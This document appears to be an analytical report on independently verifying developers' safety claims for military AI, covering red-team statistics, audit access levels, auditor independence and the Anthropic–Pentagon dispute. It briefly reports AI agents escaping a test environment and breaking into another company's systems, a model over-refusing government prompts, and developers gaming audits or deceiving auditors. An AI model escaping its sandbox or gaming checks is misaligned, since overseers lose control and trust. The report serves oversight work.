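# Independent verification of developers' safety assurances for defence AI

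## Safety claims about defence AI and the people who could check them

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence for office work and for fighting. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise intelligence, draft plans and write code, increasingly on classified networks. Other systems identify vehicles in drone footage, rank possible targets or steer a weapon in the last seconds of its flight. The two kinds of work overlap. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) cites Washington Post reporting that by March 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude was proposing targets in the US campaign in Iran from inside a Palantir system.

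Companies that sell defence AI usually provide a safety assurance, which is a statement that the system is safe or will stay within limits, along with any evidence they offer for it. Independent verification means that somebody other than the company finds out whether the statement is true. Accountants routinely do this for company finances. In defence AI, verification is patchy, partly because much of the evidence is secret and partly because many assurances are too vague to check.

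A hypothetical supplier tells a defence ministry that its targeting assistant, a program that searches surveillance imagery and proposes things to strike, "has been red-teamed, has ethical guardrails and was reviewed by our ethics committee". The supplier may be sincere, but a checker needs a claim that evidence could prove false, and it is hard to think of evidence that would disprove this one.

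### Restating the three claims

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or misbehave. The supplier's first claim would be true even if two of its engineers had spent one afternoon testing, found forty ways to make the assistant propose a hospital as a target, and fixed none of them. The supplier could instead make a claim worth checking, for example that between March and May six testers who had not built the assistant made 2,000 attempts to get version 3.2, set up as the brigade will use it, to propose a protected site; that eleven attempts worked; and that the company then changed the software, so the same attacks now fail.

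Each part of that claim could be wrong. The evidence for it would be the test plan, the logs of the attempts and a list of the known faults the company accepted. The logs can be used to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, here 0.55 per cent. A second team could repeat the work and get 5 per cent. It might also find that the brigade runs version 3.4 rather than the version tested, or that the six testers only typed awkward requests, whereas a real enemy would put decoys on a roof.

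A claim of "ethical guardrails" is harder to check, because a guardrail can be a technical limit or a contractual one, and the two require different evidence. If the supplier means that the assistant will never propose a site on the protected list, however the operator words the request, testers can try to make it propose one. If the supplier means that the contract forbids strikes without human approval, software tests won't help. The checker needs the text of the contract, a way to learn how soldiers actually use the assistant, and the name of someone who can act on a breach. The supplier also has to list the forbidden uses, because the word "ethical" doesn't specify them.

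Real suppliers are often more specific than the invented one. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An outsider would still need to know whether a model that ranks targets for somebody else's missile "directs" it, and who decides which decisions are high-stakes.

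The supplier itself may be unable to tell whether its safeguards are working. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes one such case in detail. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, live safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the only live safeguard is a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court found that the ban was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means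 to enforce it and could not directly observe the department's use. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that its terms forbade those uses, but could not confirm from its own knowledge that nobody was engaged in them.

Guardrails also fail when they block work they should allow. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, but government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company. A serious claim about guardrails therefore needs figures for how often they allow forbidden requests and how often they block legitimate ones.

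The remaining claim is that the company's ethics committee reviewed the assistant. "Reviewed" does not mean "approved", and "our" implies that the company appointed the members. A testable version might say that on 4 June a committee of seven, three of them from outside the company, read the test results and the intended rules of use for this assistant, that it had the power to stop the sale, and that it allowed the sale on two conditions, both of which the company has met. The committee's terms of reference, the papers it received, its minutes and a list of anything it has ever turned down would help the buyer check this. Even a committee with real power would have to trust the 0.55 per cent figure unless somebody had already checked the testing.

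### Kinds of check and kinds of independence

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose the specification requires the assistant to find 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles in a set of stored images, and it finds 97 per cent. It passes verification, but it would still fail validation if it marked tractors as armour in low winter light, or if tired operators with twenty seconds per target accepted whatever it proposed.

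The operators' failure is called automation bias, which means delegating too much to a machine. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Lauren Kahn, an analyst and former Pentagon policy adviser, argued that the department must train its users to avoid this bias if language models are to have any real effect at scale. No test of the model alone would detect it. A supplier can do most of its verification in its own offices, but validation needs the customer's operators, data and terrain, which is one reason it matters who does the checking.

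A check on an AI system is first-party if the developer does it, second-party if the customer does, and third-party if it is done by a body that is neither. The developer knows the system best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. They propose audits in which third parties verify leading AI developers' claims using non-public information, at several levels of access. They want governments to include such audits in their purchasing requirements, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. They note that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products, which can't show whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding.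 Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments of this kind and would presumably get some of the business, but that doesn't affect the point about withheld findings.

Being a third party is not the same as being independent, though. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for software verification and validation, breaks independence into three parts:

- Technical independence: the checkers did not build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem it is supposed to solve.
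- Managerial independence: the checkers answer to a different organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine and how, and they can report without asking the developers' permission.
- Financial independence: the developer does not control the checkers' budget, so it cannot end an inconvenient inquiry by cutting off the money.

Suppose the invented supplier hired an outside security firm for its red-teaming. The firm is a third party and has technical independence. If the supplier decided which features the firm could attack and whether anyone outside the company could see the report, the firm had no managerial independence. If the supplier also paid the firm and will decide whether to hire it again, the firm lacks financial independence too. A military test office, by contrast, belongs to the customer, so its checks are second-party, but it may have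 its own budget and a chain of command that bypasses the officials buying the system.

The Anthropic lawsuit provides a real example. According to evidence that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude run their own security tests and evaluations before any new Claude model goes into operational use. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work and only responds to feedback. The Pentagon's evaluators therefore look independent of Anthropic in all three senses, but they are not independent of the Pentagon, which wants to use the model. The cloud companies are nominally third parties, but they also do business with the department.

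### Events of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to every contract for AI services within 180 days. This clause lets the government use a system for any purpose the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier.

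Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which defines its limits largely by reference to existing law and policy. Anthropic's formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

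Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. On August 27 the California court ruled that the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, and it has since barred the government from enforcing it. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The majority read that act as not requiring a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), and the dissenting judge disagreed. The second designation remains in force. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic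 by October* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the request had appeared by December 5.

### The customer as checker

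There is a good case for leaving the checking to the armed forces, because they have the operators, the data and the networks, and their own people may die if a system fails. A defence ministry is probably the best checker available for whether the invented assistant can find tanks. It is harder to rely on the ministry's checking when an honest answer would slow it down or restrict it.

One difficulty is that the Department of War wants the system soon. In the January memo, Hegseth told the department to arrange for the latest models to reach its users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the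 risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The argument has merit, since an army with year-old models may lose to one with new ones, and newer models are often more robust. But 30 days leaves very little time for any check required before use, and evaluators have a reason to finish early when their superiors track "deployment velocity" every month.

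The Pentagon also holds almost all the evidence about how these systems behave in use. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and an outside auditor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission. Even basic facts are hard to get. When DefenseScoop asked for more information about the May agreements, the Pentagon's spokespeople did not reply, and it was unclear whether all eight companies were yet authorised to run on classified networks.

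Suppose the invented supplier promises that its assistant will serve only lawful strikes. The ministry's lawyers decide, at the moment of use, which strikes are lawful, so the promise can hardly be found false unless the ministry rules against itself. Tillipman makes the same point about any-lawful-use clauses, which the government is the first and often the only party to interpret at the time. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Much of the reporting suggests that the AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Under those agreements, the supplier has only the remedies it managed to negotiate. Constitutional and surveillance law still binds the government whatever the contract says, but a court would normally reach the question long after the event.

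Finally, the customer can punish a supplier for raising a problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. A buyer should want to hear about the reliability problem from the people who trained the model. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of a February meeting, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. A vendor may raise no concerns because its model is more reliable, because it has not looked for problems, or because it wants the contract.

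Seventeen former national security officials warned in a brief that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, held that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its public advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Any customer may decline to buy, as the California court also accepted, but the officials worry about the further step of making other contractors drop the product. There is no public evidence yet that other developers have weakened their safeguards or kept quiet about a weakness as a result, though such evidence would be hard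 to find.

The litigation also exposed a disagreement about how much the Pentagon's own tests can show. At the appeal hearing in May, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" and another said it remained unpredictable, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company has no access to the model once it is deployed. In California, however, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and the judge noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would miss a hidden bias. If the Pentagon's tests cannot show how a model will behave in operations, that limit applies to the models from the May agreements as well as to Claude. If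 they can, Claude's unpredictability was a weak reason for excluding Anthropic, and the case against the company rests on the contract term and trust.

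## What access and independence an outside auditor needs

The developer holds the model, the test results and the records behind them, and only the armed forces know how they use the system. How much an outside auditor can justifiably conclude depends on how much of this they share. Brundage and colleagues describe in detail how audits could work for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Much of their scheme also applies to defence, although secrecy makes nearly every step harder.

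### Agreeing what to check

Before testing, the auditor and the developer agree which claims the audit will cover and which standard the auditor will apply. An auditor can check the invented supplier's claim that 0.55 per cent of attacks on its targeting assistant succeed, but somebody also has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations, industry practice and the companies' own policies as well as their claims, because a company that claimed only to have "thought about safety" would pass an audit that checked nothing else. They concede that no criteria for frontier AI are yet both widely accepted and detailed enough to use.

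A developer can weaken an audit by leaving out some versions of a model. Most AI companies run many versions, including some for particular government customers with different guardrails, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the others. The Pentagon, for example, would have learned very little about the safeguards on Claude Gov from an audit of the commercial version of Claude. The auditor can conclude nothing about an excluded version, and a casual reader of the report may not notice the gap. The auditor therefore needs the right to widen the scope when something looks wrong, and the report needs to list what the audit excluded and why.

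In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The outside inquiry that followed had a very tight scope. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. OpenAI (2026) named METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety organisations, as the assessors of the models' behaviour, and said it had also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models did on the affected networks. The seven questions may well have been the right ones, but without access to the main model the researchers could not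 run it again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour.

### What each level of access shows

At the lowest level of access, often called black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. This is enough to disprove a claim. If the supplier says that its assistant never proposes a hospital, one prompt that makes it do so proves the supplier wrong. Confirming a claim this way is much harder, especially if the developer limits the number of queries. After 300 random attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, nearly twice what the supplier claims. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get only this kind of access, and that some find the provider has changed the model partway through their tests.

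The developer can also let the auditor query the system without its guardrails, either by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that was not trained to refuse. The auditor can then see what the system would do if the guardrails failed, and measure the guardrails' effect by comparing results with and without them. An auditor who never sees the unguarded system cannot establish the most harm it could do. This matters more in defence because a military customer may ask for fewer guardrails than the public gets.

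Deeper access covers the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Partial, or grey-box, access might include the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to each word. White-box access covers everything, and an auditor with the weights can also retrain the model to test for hidden abilities.

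Goyal and colleagues found that how much this helps depends on the question. They trained small neural networks (probes) to do an auditor's job, and varied how far into a model the probe had access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They scored two of the three tasks on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

In one of those tasks, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the average score to roughly 0.7. In a second task, probes had to detect lies by four large language models. They averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and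 that layer. The third task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries and larger probes helped far more in that task than access to the model's internals.

For a defence buyer, this suggests that many queries may be enough to answer a question about averages, such as how often the assistant mistakes tractors for tanks. If the buyer suspects that the developer is feeding the auditor false answers, more queries may not help at all. Even full access has limits. When Goyal and colleagues tried their best-equipped lie detectors on kinds of lie that the probes had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The experiments were also much simpler than a real audit. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the language models in the lie-detection task had mostly lied because the researchers told them to.

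An auditor can find out only from training records, test logs, minutes and staff whether the six testers had no part in building the assistant, whether the company threw away an earlier round of tests that went badly, and whether the ethics committee saw the results before it approved the sale. Brundage and colleagues call access to these sources "outside-the-box" access. It is separate from access to the model, so a developer could grant either without the other. An auditor with the weights and no records can describe how the system behaves but not whether the company knew about a fault when it sold the system.

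### Testing, interviewing and challenging the evidence

The auditor should choose its own tests and keep them secret from the developer. A developer that sees the tests can train its model to pass them, so a better score the next year might reflect memorisation rather than improved safety. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, but companies in the existing pilots have often declined to promise this. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive "canary" data in the tests, which would later show up in a model that had trained on them.

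Auditors can use interviews to check whether people follow the documented procedures, but the developer can control who talks. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. Internal surveys found that 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An auditor who had met only people chosen by their managers could easily have missed this. An AI auditor who cannot choose the interviewees, or see them alone, therefore cannot conclude that nobody inside the company objected.

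The auditor then has to challenge the developer's own evidence. For the targeting assistant, it would count the attempts in the raw logs, rerun a sample of them, and ask about any tests run outside March to May. It would also check whether the tested model is the same as the one the brigade uses. One proposed method is to compare statistical signatures of the two models' outputs. If the supplier provides only a summary, the auditor can report that the supplier claims a rate of 0.55 per cent, but cannot confirm that the figure is right or that the supplier did not choose its best three months.

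When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This rule is hard to apply in defence because the developer often has a good reason. The customer may have classified the system's logs, or the developer may never have had them. The auditor then has no grounds to suspect the developer but still doesn't know what the logs contain.

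### Reporting and following up

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and recommend fixes for any problems. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would record any objections. The company's board and senior executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

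The developer usually wants to control what becomes public. If it can delete whatever it likes, readers cannot tell whether the auditor found nothing or the developer removed the findings. METR has shown one way around this problem by reading an unredacted safety document from Anthropic, which let it say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

An audit also goes out of date. The developer may add a tool, loosen a filter or release a new version, and any of these could invalidate an earlier result. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when something important changes, although they admit that the field has not agreed on what counts as important. If the developer does not tell the auditor about updates, the auditor can vouch only for the system it tested. With a military system, the customer might make the change itself,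 on a network that neither the developer nor the auditor can see.

### The four assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an audit could also find with high assurance that a company's safety is poor.

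| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What it can detect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documented safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
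| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of internals; all guardrails removable; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals and training data; the right to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
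| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach that level, which most outside assessments did not. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

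AAL-1 is a modest standard for a system that proposes bombing targets, because the auditor takes most of the supplier's statements at face value. An AAL-1 audit of the targeting assistant might well catch an attack success rate of 5 per cent where the supplier had claimed 0.55 per cent, but it would probably not catch a supplier that had hidden bad results. A ministry that wants protection against being misled needs at least AAL-3, which the paper describes as very difficult at present.

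Auditors also need enough time. The Pentagon allows 30 days to get a newly released model to its users. An AAL-1 audit could take all 30 days, and an AAL-2 audit would run well past that deadline unless the auditors began months before release. Outside evaluators have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. A department that kept to the 30-day target could still use deeper audits to examine a company's general practices, then run quick tests on each new release. This would be possible because a company's management and safety culture change more slowly than its models.

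The levels also leave out much of what armed forces buy. Brundage and colleagues wrote them for companies that develop general-purpose models and keep the weights secret, so they don't cover an image recogniser on a drone or a contractor that builds a targeting tool on another company's language model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a contractor would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model. The ministry might therefore need audits of both companies, and the contractor may be unable to make the model's developer agree to one.

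### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still go easy on a company that could hire it again, even if the fee does not depend on the result. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, one of the largest in American business, while earning about $25 million from auditing the company and another $27 million from advising it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, that everyone involved disclose their financial ties, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and its auditor. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, the warning threshold for one client's share of a firm's annual fees is typically 10 or 15 per cent, but they doubt that auditors could stay below it with so few frontier developers.

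A more thorough solution would be to have someone other than the developer pay the auditor. Insurers could do so, and they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a regulator's fund, an industry levy, or the businesses that use the models. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, and would require outside payment from AAL-3 upwards.

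Even an unpaid auditor depends on the developer for access. Developers mostly grant access voluntarily, so an auditor that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get to test the next model. Changing who pays the auditor would not remove this pressure unless a law or purchasing contract also gave the auditor a right of access.

### Clearances, secrecy and a small market

In defence, the auditor also needs a security clearance, a secure place to work, and permission to learn what the system is for. The government controls all three, so as the customer it can decide who audits its supplier and can end an audit by withdrawing its permission.

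Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, studied how such conditions affect the supply of and demand for AI assurance in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute's security research centre produced the study with support from Imperial College London. The researchers reviewed government guidance and public information on the market, and held 15 interviews with officials and assurance providers between August and October 2025. They use "assurance" to cover legal, ethical and procedural checks as well as technical testing.

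The study found that AI assurance varies greatly between organisations. The intelligence agencies do most of their own, because they had the skills and adopted AI before there was much of an outside market for assurance. The armed forces have "pockets of excellence" in assessing technology generally, but interviewees called their AI assurance "nascent", and several said outside help was critical because the Ministry of Defence lacks the staff to do it all. Police forces had the National Physical Laboratory test their live facial recognition, and the laboratory hired a private company.

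Officials wanted outside checks partly because they distrusted suppliers' claims about their own products. Several things stopped them from buying more of these checks. With no certification scheme, they could not easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. Some buyers assumed that anything the government had bought must already have been assured. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Money was also short, and much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence would not arrive until 2027.

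Customers often gave assessors little access to training data or to details of how a system would be used, and official guidance rarely specified what "safe" or "responsible" required in a given case. Short contracts made it risky for assessors, particularly small firms, to develop specialised services. Interviewees also complained that assessors concentrate on frontier AI when defence needs checks on a much wider range of systems, a gap that the assurance levels also leave.

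Secrecy narrows the choice of auditor further. A defence body may have to use people with security clearances or "List X" companies, which have government approval to hold classified material on their own premises. Karner and colleagues heard that police forces cannot describe sensitive needs to the whole market and so return to the same few vetted firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI, and presumably only some of them could get a clearance or would want one.

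A study based on 15 interviews can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. Some interviewees sell assurance and would benefit from a bigger market, which the study was meant to help create. The study did not test whether outside assessors find faults that government teams miss. Still, officials and providers described many of the same problems from opposite sides, which makes it less likely that providers were complaining only to win business.

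A vetted firm that does mostly classified work has one main customer, so a limit of 10 or 15 per cent of revenue from a single client would put it out of business. The defence company QinetiQ, for example, runs testing and evaluation at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under long-term agreements. There is no suggestion that this has distorted its results. But even if a firm in that position were paid by the ministry and had no ties to a system's developer, it would still have a conflict of interest, because telling the ministry to delay a system it badly wanted would disappoint the firm's largest client.

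Karner and colleagues suggest certifying assessors, offering multi-year partnerships, and trying outside firms first on low-risk uses. These measures would probably bring more firms into the market, but they would do less for independence while the same ministry buys the AI, clears the assessors and pays them. It would help if a separate body held the budget and appointed the assessor.

### Does outside access create leaks?

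The strongest reason to keep auditors out is that they might leak what they learn. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its guardrails. Audit findings on a targeting system are dangerous too, because an enemy could use a list of decoys that fool it. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, so the worry is realistic. Each additional person with access adds some risk, however honest they are.

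Armed forces routinely manage the security risk of giving people access by vetting them. Cleared assessors are in principle no riskier than the cleared contractors who build and maintain the systems. As described above, however, vetting shrinks the pool of assessors and gives the customer a veto over who does the checking.

In an on-site review, the auditor works on the developer's or the ministry's premises, using monitored computers, and takes away only cleared notes, so the material stays in the building. Companies similarly let a separate "clean team" see secrets before a merger that the rest of the buyer's staff may not. On-site review also makes it easy for the host to watch the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

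Some auditors could work inside the company permanently, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would see more and take less information off site. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access and a larger number of outsiders with more independence but less access.

Another precaution is to divide access, so that one assessor sees the weights, another the training data and a third the operational logs. A single leak then does less damage. However, many failures come from how parts of a system work together, and an assessor who sees only one part will miss them. At least one lead auditor has to see enough of each part to combine the findings.

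Technology may eventually make it easier to audit models without exposing confidential information. Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer chip, can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, still need too much computing power to be practical at scale.

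The auditor can also publish its conclusions and keep the details secret. For the targeting assistant, it might announce that it tested version 3.2 at AAL-2, confirmed the supplier's figure, and could not see operational logs. None of that would help an enemy much. The public could not check these conclusions, so somebody with no stake in the purchase should read the full report. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted report to an oversight body that can also inspect the auditor's work.

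Together, these remedies answer most of the objection. The danger of leaks is a good reason to restrict who sees a model's weights or a list of its weaknesses, and to require those people to work in a secure room. But an ethics committee's terms of reference, the number of red-team attempts and the name of the version tested would not tell an enemy how to defeat the system, so the danger of leaks is a poor reason to withhold them.

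## How to test whether a red-team result holds

An auditor with enough access can obtain the logs behind a claim such as the invented supplier's 0.55 per cent, and can recalculate the figure in seconds. It takes much longer to find out which attacks and which system the figure covers, how much of it is due to chance, and whether the attempts were scored correctly.

### What a success rate depends on

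Even the more checkable version of the supplier's claim, eleven successes in 2,000 attempts, leaves several test conditions unspecified, and changing any of them could change the success rate.

| Condition | In the supplier's claim | A different choice that could change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Not stated | An enemy who tampers with what the cameras see, rather than an operator who words a request badly |
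| System version | 3.2, in the brigade's configuration | Version 3.4, or 3.2 with a different list of protected sites |
| Testers' skill | They had not built the assistant | Imagery analysts, who may notice faults that programmers miss |
| Testers' time | March to May, hours not stated | A week of full-time work on one promising weakness |
| Testers' access | Not stated | Filters off, or a view of the model's internal scores |
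| Definition of success | The assistant proposes a protected site | Counting only proposals at the top of the list, or only those an operator accepts |
| Judge | Not stated | A program instead of a lawyer |

A red-team result can change when testers have more time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that its red-teamers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. This was roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A team that stopped after an hour would have called the newer model secure.

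Buyers usually can't compare one supplier's attack success rate with another's. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, used 15 attacks of one family on a range of models. The success rates ran from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Those figures are comparable because one tester produced them with one method. (Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself. It has also built other safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose model still came last.) A buyer couldn't tell which system is safer by comparing the supplier's 0.55 per cent with Gemini's 2.3 per cent, because the attacks, the forbidden behaviour and the judges all differ.

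Two testers can get different success rates from the same logs if one counts the share of attempts that succeed and the other counts the share of attackers who succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 0.55 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 42 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a clean run can prove

Suppose a second team makes 300 attempts on the assistant and none works. If the true success rate is p, each attempt has a chance of 1 − p of coming to nothing, and n independent attempts all come to nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants the largest p that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time, so it solves

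(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate, here 1 per cent. To show that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, the team needs about 3,000 clean attempts, and each further tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many.

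Showing that a disaster is very rare takes an impractical amount of testing. Navaie, of Lancaster University, points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe to demonstrate that. Navaie offers the aviation figure as an analogy, not a target for AI, but it shows why testing alone can't support a claim that something will practically never happen.

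The supplier recorded some successes, so it needs an interval, not just an upper bound. Eleven successes in 2,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.27 to 0.98 per cent. A second team that got ten successes in 200 attempts, or 5 per cent, could rule out luck, because at the supplier's rate it should have seen about one. It would then need to find out which of the conditions in the table had changed. A second team that got none in 200 would have learned much less, since a system with the supplier's claimed rate would produce that result a third of the time.

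These calculations all assume independent attempts. Red-teamers often take a few basic ideas and reword each many times. If 2,000 clean attempts were 20 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and the rewordings of an idea always worked or failed together, the team would effectively have made 20 trials. The upper bound would then be about 14 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent. An auditor can check for this by asking how the testers generated the attempts.

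### Adversaries who adapt

The bound covers the average over attempts like those the testers made. It works reasonably well for estimating accidents, such as how often an ordinary operator will come across a bad proposal, provided the test requests resemble ordinary ones. It is less reliable for deliberate attacks, because an enemy does not pick them at random.

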